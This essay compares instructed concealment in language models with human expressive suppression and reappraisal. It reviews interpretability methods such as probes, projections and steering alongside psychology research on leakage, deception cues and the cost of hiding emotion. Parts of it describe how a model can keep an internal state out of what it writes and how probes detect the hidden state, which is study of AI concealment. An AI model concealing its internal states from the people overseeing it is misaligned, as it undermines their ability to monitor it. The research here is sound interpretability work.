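# Whether instructed concealment in language models resembles suppression or reappraisal internally

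## What does it mean for a model to hold a state and conceal it?

In instructed concealment, a user prompts a large language model to keep a concept, a fact or an emotion out of what it writes. For example, the prompt might cast the model as Dana, a tenant furious that her landlord has ignored a leaking ceiling for six weeks, and ask for a polite email that shows no anger. Current models can easily write an email that thanks the landlord for his time, describes the leak and proposes a visit on Thursday. Is anything that corresponds to Dana's fury still active inside the model while it writes the email, or has the request for politeness replaced it with something calmer?

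People often face the same request, and they can meet it in at least two ways. Dana could stay furious and keep her anger out of the email. Or she could remind herself that the landlord has just come out of hospital, and become less angry. The landlord could not tell from the email which she had done. *Towards Human-Like Interaction* (2026), which proposes a way to give language models lasting personalities and moods, concludes from the psychology of emotion that a change of tone in a model's reply is not enough to show that its internal affect changed. Researchers have to measure inside the model to find out.

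### Two ways of not showing an emotion

Psychologists call the first way expressive suppression and the second reappraisal. The standard definitions come from James Gross. Expressive suppression means inhibiting emotional behaviour that is already going on, as when a card player keeps a poker face over a great hand (Gross and John, 2003). Reappraisal means interpreting a situation in a way that changes its emotional impact. For example, a nervous applicant might treat an admissions interview as a chance to find out how much she likes the school rather than as a test of her worth.

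An emotion takes time to unfold, and Gross (2002) argues that strategies for managing it differ in when they have their main effect. Reappraisal comes early, before the emotional response has fully formed, so it can change everything that follows. Expressive suppression comes late and acts on behaviour. Cutuli (2014), in *Cognitive reappraisal and expressive suppression strategies role in the emotion regulation*, adds that because the emotion keeps producing new responses, a person suppressing it has to keep holding them back.

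Instructions to reappraise concern the emotion itself, while instructions to suppress concern what an observer can see. In *Antecedent- and Response-Focused Emotion Regulation*, Gross (1998) showed 120 people a disgusting film. He told some of them to think about it in such a way that they would feel nothing, and others to behave so that someone watching would not know they felt anything. The two instructions also had different effects on the participants' bodies, which is why the distinction is worth applying to language models.

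Thought suppression, a third activity often confused with these two, means trying not to think of something. The classic demonstration is the psychologist Daniel Wegner's instruction not to think of a white bear. A person following it fails as soon as the bear comes to mind, even if she never says a word, whereas the poker player is free to think about his hand and has to in order to play it. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025), which tests language models for something similar, summarises one explanation of why the bear tends to come to mind, which is that a person can only check whether she is avoiding a thought by bringing it up.

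AI papers use "suppress" both for keeping a thought out of mind and for hiding it. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, start from Wegner's experiment, in which people tried not to think of a white bear, but they instruct their models not to *mention* a concept. That instruction restricts what the model says, so it is closer to hiding a thought. Psychologists sometimes group different kinds of suppression too. *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions*, a meta-analysis, puts the suppression of expressive behaviour, thoughts and emotions under a single heading.

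The analogy with expressive suppression also has a limit. Suppression in Gross's sense means holding back the signs of an emotion that is already under way. Dana's prompt supplies something similar, but a prompt that says only "do not mention knives" gives the model nothing already under way to hold back.

### How a transformer writes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, anywhere from dozens to more than a hundred according to *When emotion descriptors fail*, an explanatory forum post. Each layer does two things. In the attention step, it looks back at earlier tokens and brings over information from them. In the second step, it transforms what has now gathered at the current token.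 Neither step overwrites the vector. Each adds its result to it:

vector after the layer = vector before the layer + what attention brings + what the second step adds

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the newest token to score every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token. The model adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

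A transformer has less need than a person to hold an emotion over time, because the word "furious" stays in the prompt and every token of Dana's email can draw on it through attention. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, reports signs that models work this way. The model's emotion representations mostly followed whichever emotion was relevant to the next few words. In 16 short texts about two people with different emotions, the activity for one person's emotion rose again in the later layers when the text referred back to that person.

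The same team looked for a signal that would mark a speaker's emotion at every token, whether or not the emotion was relevant there, and did not find one they trusted. They suggest that such a state, if it exists, may take a form too complicated for their methods to detect, or may be stored at earlier tokens, where attention can retrieve it. Finding little anger in the model's activations during polite sentences therefore doesn't show that the anger is gone, because it may just not be relevant to those sentences.

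A measurement at one layer can also miss a concept that is present at another. A concept can be strongly present in the middle layers and absent by the final layer, where the model chooses the next token. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, calls a concept "silent" when its trace has faded by the final layer, and compares one that is still there to a "motor impulse", something close to being said.

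### Reading a state and pushing on it

To detect anger in the residual stream, researchers need to know how the model represents it there. They usually start from a concept direction, along which activity rises when the model represents a given concept. To find the direction for aquariums, Lindsey asked the model to talk about them, recorded the residual stream just before it answered, and subtracted the average recording for 100 other words, leaving roughly what is specific to aquariums. Sofroniew and colleagues studied emotions. For each of 171 emotions, they had the model write 12 stories on each of 100 topics about characters who felt that emotion, without using the emotion word or its synonyms. They averaged the residual stream over the stories for each emotion, subtracted the average across all emotions, and then removed patterns that also appeared in emotionally neutral text.

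With a direction in hand, measuring is simple arithmetic. Real residual streams have thousands of numbers, but imagine one with three. Say the anger direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1, and at some word in Dana's email the residual stream is (2, 1, 5). The projection onto the anger direction is

0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 5 = 2.0

A projection of 2 means little until it is compared with a no-instruction baseline, which is the same task with no mention of the concept. Suppose a prompt that doesn't mention fury produces an email about the same leak, and the activation at the matching word is (0.5, 0.25, 5). The projection there is 0.5. The difference of 1.5 is evidence that the activation at that word in the original email carries some information about Dana's anger.

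A probe is a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples to detect a property from the activations. Ramnauth and Scassellati use a probe of the form σ(w·h + b), where h is the residual stream, w and b are set during training, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. If w were the anger direction above and b were −1, the probe would give 0.73 for Dana's email and 0.38 for the baseline.

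Ramnauth and Scassellati note that their probes show only that information about a concept can be recovered, not whether the model uses it. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) reports a more awkward finding from applying the story method to static word vectors, which give each word a fixed list of numbers regardless of context. Emotions could also be decoded from averages of these vectors, even on new topics and even when the stories never named the emotion. One of the original "desperate" stories, about a man who faces arrest and has lost his job and his wife, shows why. It never uses the word "desperate", but it is full of words that usually appear near it. Similarly, "leak", "six weeks" and "third message" in Dana's email tend to appear near anger in ordinary writing, so a probe might respond to them even in a perfectly calm email. That is a good reason for the baseline to contain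 the same complaint.

Probes leave open whether activity along a direction affects a model's behaviour. To test this, researchers steer the model by adding or removing activity along that direction and check whether its behaviour changes. In the toy example, adding three units of the anger direction moves the residual stream from (2, 1, 5) to (3.8, 3.4, 5) and raises the projection from 2 to 5. Subtracting two units from the original state instead brings the projection to zero. If the email's tone then changes, activity along that direction can affect what the model writes.

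Sofroniew and colleagues steered a model with their emotion directions. They had the model choose between pairs of activities and used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating used in chess. Adding the "blissful" direction while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. The word-vector result does not undermine this evidence, since it concerns only what can be decoded. But while steering shows that adding a direction changes behaviour, it does not show that the model uses that direction when nobody adds it.

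### What counts as a state

A state here is a pattern in a model's activations that represents a concept, fact or emotion and can affect what the model writes. Projections and probes give evidence about what a pattern represents, and steering gives evidence about whether it can affect the model's writing.

Saying that a model holds a state does not imply that it feels anything. Sofroniew and colleagues say that their results do not imply subjective experience. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), a philosophical treatment of the same experiments, takes them as evidence about emotion *concepts*, which are much less than a complete artificial emotion. The question of concealment does not depend on whether models have feelings, because it also applies to a model that is hiding a password, where no feeling is at issue.

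Dana's being fictional also matters less than one might expect, because Sofroniew and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 uses much the same emotion directions for the AI assistant, the user and invented characters. One of their test dialogues is nearly the same as Dana's case. In it, Cameron, whose company has passed him over for promotion three times, is privately desperate about medical bills but chats calmly with a coworker about the colleague who got the job.

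A model can represent an emotion without expressing it, even when it hasn't been told to conceal it. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) tested versions of two small open models, Qwen3-4B and LLaMA 3.2-3B, and found that with no special prompt they tended to answer emotional messages in a neutral, professional tone. Dana's email might therefore have been polite without the instruction, and an experimenter has to check this before crediting the instruction.

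### Hold it, don't mention it, don't think about it

Experiments on concealment use three different instructions, and a good deal of confusion comes from treating them as one.

Lindsey asked Claude models to write a particular sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums. Following this instruction means holding the concept internally while keeping it out of the text.

Ramnauth and Scassellati gave their models a task, such as describing an arctic environment, and told them not to mention a white bear. This instruction restricts only the text, so a model may comply however strongly it represents bears internally. Even when a model follows such an instruction exactly, its output may contain traces of the concealed state, which is called leakage. For example, a description of a kitchen that never uses the word "knife" can dwell on cutting boards and chopping.

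In the second arm of Lindsey's experiment, the model was told to write the sentence and *not* think about aquariums. Taken literally, this instruction requires the concept to be absent internally as well. It is the only one of the three that corresponds to Wegner's thought suppression, but it is slightly unfair to a transformer because the prompt has to contain the word "aquariums". Lindsey suspects that some of the model's attention draws on earlier tokens fairly indiscriminately and carries a little of everything forward. Some activity above the baseline may therefore result only from reading the instruction, rather than from anything like a suppressed thought returning in a human.

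The same reading can therefore mean different things depending on the instruction. A raised projection on the aquarium direction is a success under the first instruction, a failure under the third, and neither under the second. When a paper reports that a "suppressed" concept remains active, interpreting that result starts with checking which instruction the prompt contained.

Dana's prompt combines the first two instructions. It gives the model an emotion and tells it not to let the emotion show, which is very nearly what Gross told the participants who had to hide their disgust. The prompt does not include an instruction to reappraise, which would have to offer Dana another way of seeing her landlord. But it does not rule out reappraisal either, and people told only to look calm sometimes become calmer.

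## What happens in the body when people hide or rethink an emotion?

Most research on hiding emotions rests on the process model, which Gross set out in 1998. According to the model, hiding an emotion changes only what other people can see, while rethinking the situation changes the feeling itself. If people told only to look calm do become calmer, that would count against the model. Experiments on negative emotions mostly support it, but the evidence from the body and the brain is less consistent.

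### The process model

In the process model, an emotion begins when a person evaluates a cue. For example, Dana sees that her landlord has left another message unanswered and takes the silence as contempt. This evaluation sets off response tendencies in her experience (she feels angry), her physiology (her heart and sweat glands react) and her behaviour (she wants to scowl and type in capitals). These are tendencies because she can still adjust them before they become responses that someone else could observe or measure.

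She can therefore intervene at two points. Before the tendencies arise, she can avoid the landlord's messages, put a bucket under the leak so that it bothers her less, turn her attention elsewhere, or reappraise. Once they have arisen, she has to change the tendencies themselves, as in expressive suppression.

Gross predicted different effects from the two strategies. Reappraisal makes the evaluation milder, so Dana should feel less, show less and have a calmer body. Expressive suppression works only on behaviour, so it should not change the feeling. Its effect on the body should be mixed. Holding back behaviour takes extra effort, which should raise activity in the sympathetic nervous system, the system that readies the body for action and, among other things, makes the palms sweat and narrows the blood vessels in the fingers. But a person who holds back behaviour also moves less, which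 should slow her heart.

The finding that people still feel an emotion while hiding it conflicts with the facial feedback hypothesis, which holds that expressions influence feelings, so keeping a straight face should dull the emotion. Gross thought the existing evidence counted against this prediction. He also acknowledged that his model runs in one direction, from cue to response, whereas real emotions involve feedback.

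### Experiments on hiding

In 1993, Gross and Levenson showed people a disgusting film and told some of them to hide their reactions. These participants showed less disgust than those who simply watched, but reported feeling as much. Their physical responses were mixed, as the process model describes. They moved less and their hearts slowed, while other cardiovascular measures and skin conductance, which rises with sweating, indicated more sympathetic activity. They also blinked more.

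Keeping a still face seems to arouse the body only when there is an emotion to hide. In *Hiding feelings* (1997), the same two researchers showed neutral, sad and amusing films to 180 women, half of whom hid their reactions. Hiding had no physiological effect during the neutral film but had clear effects during the sad and amusing ones.

Gross's 1998 experiment added reappraisal, with 40 people in each of three groups. Everyone first watched a film of burn victims without instructions on how to respond, and the groups reacted alike. They then watched a 64-second close-up of an arm amputation. The reappraisal group tried to watch with detachment and concentrate on the technical side of the procedure, the suppression group hid their feelings, and the control group just watched. A hidden camera filmed the participants, and four coders rated the recordings without knowing which instructions each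 person had received.

Both strategies reduced the disgust visible on participants' faces. Coders' ratings of it rose by 2.30 points in the control group, 0.82 in the reappraisal group and 0.35 in the suppression group. Only reappraisal reduced the disgust participants reported feeling, and only suppression raised sympathetic activity. The pulse of blood in the finger, which weakens as the vessels narrow, dropped by 6.08 units in the suppression group, compared with 3.25 in the control group and 2.70 in the reappraisal group. Finger temperature also fell further in the suppression group. Skin conductance rose by 0.79 units in that group, compared with 0.34 and 0.13 in the other two, but this evidence is weaker because Gross used a one-sided test, which is more lenient. He did so because earlier studies had led him to expect a rise.

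Contrary to prediction, the suppression group neither moved less than the control group nor had slower heart rates. Gross's explanation, which seems plausible, is that the control group was already sitting stiller than before the film, which left little room for a drop.

The failed prediction about reappraisal matters more. People who feel less disgust because they evaluated the film differently should also have calmer bodies, but Gross could not distinguish the reappraisal group's physiological responses from the control group's. He suggests that the film may have been too strong for reappraisal to stop its bodily effects, or that reappraisal may not affect physiology. He also describes a 1964 experiment in which it apparently did. Lazarus and Alfert showed students a film of a circumcision ritual, in some cases with a soundtrack that denied the pain and emphasized the joyful side of the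 occasion. Students who heard the soundtrack had slower heart rates and lower skin conductance than students who watched in silence. By Gross's count, however, only one later study had replicated this and at least one had failed to.

The suppression group's arousal also began before the film started. In the minute when participants received their instructions, finger pulse dropped by 4.13 units in the suppression group and by only 0.13 in the control group, a wider gap than during the film. It also dropped by 2.26 units in the reappraisal group, but once the film started, that group was no different from the control group. Part of the arousal measured under suppression may therefore come from the strain of preparing to hide a reaction.

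The groups also did not keep strictly to their own strategies. Afterwards, participants rated how much they had tried to feel nothing, and how much they had felt emotions but tried to hide them. The reappraisal group scored higher on trying to feel nothing, and the suppression group on hiding. But the two groups differed much less from each other (t-values of 2.2 and 2.0) than from the control group (8.8 and 7.3). People told to hide their disgust evidently also made some attempt not to feel it.

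### What the pooled results look like

*Dealing with feeling* (Webb, Miles and Sheeran, 2012) combined 306 experimental comparisons of strategies for regulating emotion. It gives each effect as *d*, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. The effect was 0.36 for reappraising the emotional situation and 0.32 for suppressing the expression of emotion. The two strategies look about equally good only because each figure averages over what people felt, what they showed and how their bodies reacted.

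*Emotion Regulation*, a university textbook chapter, gives the breakdown from the same meta-analysis for the two broader families of strategies. A positive number means the response changed in the intended direction.

| Family of strategies | Felt emotion | Visible behaviour | Physiology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive change (includes reappraisal) | 0.45 | 0.55 | no significant effect |
| Response modulation (includes expressive suppression) | no significant effect | 0.90 | −0.19 |

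If scores follow a normal distribution, a *d* of 0.90 means that the average person told to hide an emotion shows less of it than about 82 per cent of people given no such instruction. Hiding an emotion has no reliable effect on the feeling, though, and slightly increases bodily arousal. In the pooled results, cognitive change also has no reliable effect on physiology, which matches Gross's experiment but contradicts his model.

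But response modulation is broader than expressive suppression, so the bottom row may not describe expressive suppression exactly. Webb and colleagues distinguish four types of response modulation, and one of them, trying to suppress the *experience* of an emotion, had a pooled effect of −0.04. The physiological figure also combines measures that can move in opposite directions. When Gross and Levenson's participants hid their disgust, their hearts slowed while their skin conductance rose. Averaging a drop with a rise can give a small number even if both are real.

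### Does hiding an emotion ever weaken it?

With 40 people per group, Gross could easily have missed a small drop in felt disgust under suppression, because people differ so much in how disgusted they get. A within-subject design removes much of that noise by comparing each person's responses across conditions. Jones, Isaacowitz and Ayduk (2024), in *Conceal and Don't Feel as Much?*, ran two such studies with high statistical power. In one, people felt less negative emotion during expressive suppression than when they responded naturally. In the other, more strikingly, they felt less during suppression than when they made their own general attempts to reduce their negative emotion.

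The design can't be the whole explanation, because other within-subject experiments have found no such drop. In *The effect of cognitive reappraisal and expression suppression on sadness*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2022) showed sad pictures to 28 students, who rated their sadness from 1 to 9. The average was 4.70 when they only viewed the pictures, 4.57 when they kept a neutral face and 3.71 when they reappraised. The small drop with a neutral face is in the direction that Jones and colleagues would expect but is nowhere near significant, though the sample was also small.

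The effect of hiding an emotion may depend on the emotion. The women in *Hiding feelings* reported less amusement when they hid their reactions, and Cutuli concludes more generally that expressive suppression reduces positive feelings but not negative ones. The effect may also depend on culture. *Trait self-consciousness predicts amygdala activation and its functional brain connectivity*, a brain-imaging study, cites evidence that expressive suppression works as well as reappraisal at reducing immediate emotion in East Asian populations. However, 55 per cent of the participants in Gross's 1998 experiment were Asian American, and suppression did not reduce disgust in that experiment.

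In *The consequences of effortful emotion regulation when processing distressing material*, Dunn, Billotti and colleagues (2009) had 89 people watch twelve and a half minutes of footage from the aftermath of road accidents. They told one group to suppress what they felt as well as what they showed, on the grounds that people usually want control over the feeling too. This group reported less fear than the control group, with no change in skin conductance or heart rate. However, the instruction's wording about watching with detachment and thinking objectively is nearly the same as Gross's instruction for *reappraisal*, so the reduced fear may have had nothing to do with people hiding their expressions.

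If Jones and colleagues are right that hiding a negative emotion sometimes weakens it, there are several possible explanations. One is facial feedback, in which changing the expression of an emotion changes the emotion itself. Yan and colleagues suggest instead that monitoring one's own face takes attention away from the upsetting picture. Or people told to hide a feeling may quietly reappraise, as some of Gross's participants perhaps did. Quiet reappraisal would be consistent with the process model, in which reappraisal changes the emotion. It would also mean that experimenters who tell people to hide an emotion do not know which strategy they used.

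### How early does each strategy act?

Researchers can compare the timing of the two strategies using electrical recordings from the scalp. One signal they measure is the late positive potential, a slow voltage that begins about 300 milliseconds after a picture appears and is larger when the picture provokes a stronger emotion. About two seconds before each picture, participants in Yan and colleagues' experiment saw a symbol indicating whether to reappraise, hide their feelings or just look. Reappraisal reduced the late positive potential between 300 and 1,500 milliseconds after the picture appeared. Hiding feelings, known as expressive suppression, reduced it only between 300 and 600 milliseconds. Suppression also affected an earlier signal that reflects attention, between 150 and 250 milliseconds, at one electrode over the left front of the head.

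The paper's table of average voltages contradicts this account by showing a higher late positive potential under suppression than under plain viewing. The most likely reason is that two columns were swapped, since switching them back makes the averages consistent with the differences in the text.

Earlier experiments that Yan and colleagues review disagree about whether expressive suppression or reappraisal acts first. In one, suppression acted sooner, and the proposed explanation was that people who prepare to suppress an emotion can disrupt it from the start. In another, on fear, reappraisal had an effect from 400 milliseconds and expressive suppression from 450. In a third, expressive suppression reduced the potential more than reappraisal did, although participants' own ratings favoured reappraisal.

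A defender of the process model could reply that it concerns the stage at which a strategy intervenes, not the clock time. Someone who knows that she will have to keep a straight face can look at the picture differently from the start, and the model already classes that as attention deployment, which comes before the response. I think this reply works. But if people who expect to be told to hide an emotion also change what they attend to, we can't tell from the instruction alone which kind of regulation they used. Dana is in this position, because she knows before she writes the first line that the email has to be polite.

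Brain imaging results are similarly mixed. Most of these studies measure activity in the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain that becomes more active when people see upsetting things. According to Cutuli's review, people who reappraise typically show more activity in the prefrontal cortex, which helps to control behaviour, and less in the amygdala and the insula, a region that monitors the state of the body. When Goldin and colleagues (2008) had people hide their facial reactions to disgusting films, activity rose in all three regions, roughly as one would expect if the emotion continues while the person works to contain it. But Cutuli also cites an experiment by Ohira and colleagues in which amygdala activity fell while people suppressed their emotions.

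Even with reappraisal, amygdala activity drops late. Pierce, Blair and colleagues (2022), in *Reappraisal-related downregulation of amygdala BOLD activation occurs only during the late trial window*, had participants view or reappraise negative pictures and then rate how they felt, and tracked 11 brain regions throughout each trial. Amygdala activity was no lower while participants were looking at the pictures and reappraising them, and fell only later. Presumably it takes time to think of a new interpretation and for it to have an effect.

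*Neural Correlates of Emotion Regulation in Patients with Schizophrenia and Non-Affected Siblings* suggests that it may have missed a drop like this because it averaged over whole trials. It notes that the drop in Goldin and colleagues' experiment came 10 to 15 seconds after the instruction, and cites a meta-analysis in which only 17 of 31 studies found lower amygdala activity during emotion regulation. The study also found no brain activation in healthy participants who were told to hide their emotions. The researchers could not check whether these participants had suppressed their emotions or reappraised instead, so they did not compare the groups on that condition.

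### Which measures tell the two strategies apart?

Reappraisal and suppression differ most in their effect on felt negative emotion. *Which emotion regulation strategy is efficient for whom?* compares the two strategies on six measures. On an index where zero means no effect, reappraisal of negative pictures scored 8.28 for felt emotion and suppression scored −0.002. The choice of strategy accounted for 34 per cent of the variance in felt emotion, leaving aside stable differences between people. It accounted for 3 per cent or less of the variance in facial expression, heart rate, skin conductance, and the rate and depth of breathing. Jones and colleagues' results suggest that the gap in felt emotion is sometimes smaller, because suppression can affect felt emotion too.

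Outward expression doesn't help much in telling suppression from reappraisal, because both reduce it. Results for heart rate, amygdala activity and the late positive potential vary between experiments. Sympathetic arousal is somewhat better, but mainly for comparing groups. *Anxiety, not regulation tendency, predicts how individuals regulate in the laboratory* tests whether skin conductance and the activity of two facial muscles can reveal which strategy a participant is using. Higher skin conductance was associated with suppression, as expected from Gross's results, but the coefficient for reappraisal was only −0.12. If the two strategies are equally likely to begin with, a one-unit rise in skin conductance lowers the probability that the person is reappraising from 50 to 47 per cent.

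The best measure is what people say they feel, which is a little uncomfortable because Gross asked his reappraisal group to feel nothing and then asked them how much they had felt. Some of them may have given the answer they thought he wanted. Their bodily responses did not confirm their reports, but their facial expressions did. Coders saw much less disgust than in the control group, even though nobody had told the reappraisal group to hide anything. Seven people in the other two groups also asked Gross to stop the amputation film, and he had to replace them. Nobody in the reappraisal group asked, though with numbers this small that could be chance.

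## What slips out when people conceal, and what does it cost them?

People who hide a negative emotion mostly still feel it, so some of it may show anyway, and the effort of hiding it may leave them less able to do other things. People who reappraise should have less emotion to reveal or hold back. Psychologists have tested these ideas for decades and found that some of the signs of concealment best known to the public are among the weakest.

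### The theory of leakage

In *Nonverbal Leakage and Clues to Deception*, Ekman and Friesen (1969) argued that a hidden feeling escapes through the parts of the body a person controls least. They distinguished leakage, which reveals the hidden information, from deception clues, which reveal only that the person is hiding something. Suppose Dana is angry at her landlord but smiles at him. A clenched fist would be leakage because it reveals her anger, while a smile that lasts too long would be a deception clue because he could tell that something is wrong but not what.

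Ekman and Friesen argued that a speaker learns to monitor her face closely because other people watch it, comment on it and hold her responsible for it. Hardly anyone remarks on her feet, so she pays them little attention and makes little effort to control them. Ekman and Friesen therefore expected people to lie mostly with their faces, and expected the legs and feet to be a good source of leaks, with the hands in between. They made an exception for very brief facial expressions, which can begin before the person is aware of them or able to stop them. Their theory also implies that someone who learns that her feet give her away can start keeping them still.

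Their evidence came from 120 silent films of interviews with psychiatric patients, but they could be confident that they knew what the patient was concealing in only three cases. They showed some observers only the patient's head and others only her body, and asked both groups to tick adjectives that described her. In the clearest case, 70 per cent of those who saw the head ticked "cheerful", compared with 11 per cent of those who saw the body. For "tense", the figures were 18 and 68 per cent.

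However, Ekman and Friesen thought this patient was deceiving *herself* about her illness. Their one example of a patient deliberately deceiving someone else was less clear, since 89 per cent of the people who saw only her head ticked "anxious". They thought this was because she gave up the pretence and cried near the end of the film. They also acknowledged that the films did not test their theory directly.

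The theory may apply better to hidden feelings than to hidden facts. In 1974 Ekman and Friesen reported that observers could detect deception better from the body than from the face. *Detecting Deceptive Communication from Verbal, Visual and Paralinguistic Cues*, a dissertation, replicated the finding when people lied about their emotions but not when they lied about an event.

### How much does a face give away?

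Porter and ten Brinke (2008), in *Reading Between the Lies*, analyzed facial expressions frame by frame. They showed people disgusting, sad, frightening, happy and neutral pictures and asked them to respond either genuinely or deceptively. To deceive, participants would feign an emotion, keep a neutral face, or cover one emotion with another, for example by smiling at a photograph of a severed hand. The experiment produced 697 expressions and 104,550 frames.

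Every participant showed an emotion that didn't belong in the expression at least once, but this is weaker support for the theory than it sounds, because everyone had many chances to slip. The percentages imply 41 participants who each supplied 17 expressions. A person who leaked in only one deceptive expression in five would still have a 93 per cent chance of leaking at least once in twelve.

Microexpressions, the flashes of emotion lasting between a twenty-fifth and a fifth of a second that many people associate with lie detection, were rare. They appeared in 2 per cent of the 697 expressions (about 14) and in 22 per cent of participants, and they never involved the whole face. Leaks generally lasted longer than a microexpression. *Where the truth lies*, Dalhousie University's 2008 account of the research, says that the face will betray a deceiver's true emotion, but also that meaningless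 muscle twitches sometimes occurred in genuine expressions. Untrained observers were only slightly better than chance at telling genuine expressions from deceptive ones.

Blinking is also unreliable as a general sign of concealment. Participants blinked more when they masked one emotion with another, and less when they kept a neutral face, than when they responded genuinely. But Gross and Levenson's participants, who were also trying to show nothing, blinked more while hiding disgust.

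There is much more evidence on lying than on hiding emotions. *Cues to deception* (DePaulo et al., 2003) combined 1,338 estimates of 158 possible cues and found that many had little or no connection with deceit. Of the 50 cues that at least six studies had examined, 14 differed significantly between liars and truth-tellers. Among those 14, the largest difference (*d* = 0.55) was in verbal and vocal immediacy, meaning how direct and involved a speaker seems, and the smallest (*d* = 0.12) was in how pleasant the face looked.

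These effects are small. If the scores follow normal distributions, a randomly chosen liar will seem less direct than a randomly chosen truth-teller about 65 times in 100 and have the less pleasant face about 53 times in 100. Chance alone would give 50 in each case. These figures may be too high. *Lessons From Pinocchio* uses simulations to argue that publication bias and low statistical power may have greatly inflated many published estimates.

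People don't make up for weak cues by combining them, at least without training. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006) pooled results from 24,483 judges, who were right 54 per cent of the time. They recognised 61 per cent of truths and 47 per cent of lies.

DePaulo and colleagues found stronger cues to deception when people were more motivated to succeed, especially when their self-image was at stake rather than money. This fits Ekman and Friesen's theory, which they restricted to deceptions that matter to the deceiver. Laboratory lies with no stakes may therefore understate how much people leak.

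A test of concealment should therefore not depend on any single cue, and microexpressions and blinking are especially poor ones. The comparison between deceptive and genuine responses over many trials is worth borrowing, provided that it separates leakage from deception clues. For example, DePaulo and colleagues found that liars' stories contained fewer ordinary imperfections, which a reader could look for in writing. But an unusually tidy email from Dana would not show that she was angry. Traces of anger would be better evidence, as long as they appeared more often in her emails than in those of people who had the same complaint but were not angry.

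Even then, leakage would not show whether she had suppressed the anger or reappraised the situation, because a trace can come from a strong emotion hidden well or a weak one not hidden at all.

### What hiding does to memory

*Emotion Regulation and Memory* (Richards and Gross, 2000) tested whether expressive suppression uses up attention. In the first experiment, people who hid their reactions to a film remembered its details less well than people who just watched. In the second, participants saw slides of injured people and heard each person's name, occupation and cause of injury. Hiding emotions impaired memory, but reappraising did not. In the third, people who habitually hid their emotions tended to have poorer memories, while habitual reappraisers did not.

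This fits the process model, since only the people hiding their emotions would have had to keep monitoring their faces during the slides.

But someone who reappraises a picture of an injured man to make it less grim may remember who he is and how he got hurt because she used those details in her reappraisal. This would hide any harm reappraisal does to memory. Ortner and de Koning (2013), in *Effects of Regulating Positive Emotions through Reappraisal and Suppression*, therefore tested memory for words unrelated to the pictures. They showed 65 students 18 neutral or mildly positive pictures for ten seconds each, and played an abstract word such as "concept" or "dimension" three seconds into each picture. One group just looked at the pictures, one kept a straight face, and one reappraised the pictures by inventing an unpleasant story. For a picture of a child on a beach, a student might imagine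 a rogue wave about to sweep the child away.

Afterwards the students had to pick out each word they had heard from among three synonyms. Those who had reappraised recognised fewer words than those who had just looked, a gap of roughly 0.9 standard deviations going by the reported test statistic and group sizes. For those who had kept a straight face, the gap was about 0.6, which was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. This shows that reappraisal can impair memory, but not that it does so more than keeping a straight face, because Ortner and de Koning did not compare those two groups directly.

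This result calls for caution because the students were reappraising to make themselves feel worse, and they did, so the bad mood might have hurt their memory. The effect remained when Ortner and de Koning adjusted for negative mood, but they recommend repeating the experiment with unpleasant pictures and reappraisal that reduces negative emotion. An earlier experiment by Ortner, Zelazo and Anderson partly addresses the concern about mood. People reappraising negative pictures responded more slowly on a simple reaction-time task than people who only viewed them. The students' experiment also probably understates how much suppression impairs performance, because a picture of something like a fire hydrant evokes very little emotion to hide.

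The results differ when experimenters test memory for the emotional pictures themselves. Wang, Chen and Han (2017), in *The Effects of Cognitive Reappraisal and Expressive Suppression on Memory*, divided 120 students into four groups and later asked them to describe as many pictures as they could. Average recall was 5.00 for students who had reappraised to feel less, 4.46 for those who had reappraised to feel more, 3.90 for those who had just looked and 3.67 for those who had hidden their feelings. The last two averages did not differ significantly. By contrast, Richards and Gross and most of the earlier work that Wang and colleagues review found that hiding emotions impaired memory. *Staying cool when things get hot*, a brain-imaging study of memory, also describes impairment as the established finding.

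Reappraisal often improves memory for the thing a person is reappraising and can impair memory for something unrelated. Expressive suppression has no such benefit, and how much it impairs memory varies between experiments. A drop in performance on an unrelated task is a reasonable sign that someone is making an effort, but it doesn't show which strategy they are using. Testing memory for both the thing being regulated and something unrelated would be more informative.

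People who control their expressions without hiding anything would also be a useful comparison group. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants who exaggerated their facial expressions also had impaired memory, which can't have come from holding back an emotion. Controlling one's face takes attention whether one is exaggerating an expression or hiding it, so some of the impairment attributed to concealment may come from following an extra instruction.

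### What it does to the other person

Hiding an emotion can also affect the other person in a conversation. Butler, Egloff and colleagues (2003), in *The social consequences of expressive suppression*, had pairs of women who were strangers discuss an upsetting topic. In the first experiment, they asked one woman in each pair to hide her emotions, to reappraise or to respond naturally. Hiding emotions disrupted communication and increased the partner's blood pressure response, while reappraising did neither. In a second experiment, hiding emotions also reduced rapport between the pair.

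The partners' stress is one of the clearest differences between suppression and reappraisal, and it doesn't depend on what the person regulating her emotions says she feels. The partners may have been stressed by talking about something upsetting with a person who barely reacted, rather than by sensing hidden distress. The textbook chapter *Emotion Regulation* describes results that support this explanation. People who hid their emotions, and their partners, spent the least time expressing positive emotions, so the partners may have been responding to a lack of warmth.

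Someone who is controlling her facial expression may listen less carefully. In *Emotion regulation in romantic relationships*, Richards, Butler and Gross predicted that during tense conversations, suppression would make people remember less of what the other person said and reappraisal would make them remember more.

The social effects of hiding emotion also vary with culture. *Emotion regulation and culture* (2007) found that when Americans with Western European values hid their emotions, they became less responsive in conversation, and their partners saw them more negatively. These effects were smaller among people with more Asian values, partly because they remained more responsive. If the harm depends on how responsive a person stays, a partner's discomfort is good evidence that concealment has disrupted the conversation, but not that the emotion is still there. The landlord might find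 Dana's email cold even if writing it had calmed her down completely.

### The white bear

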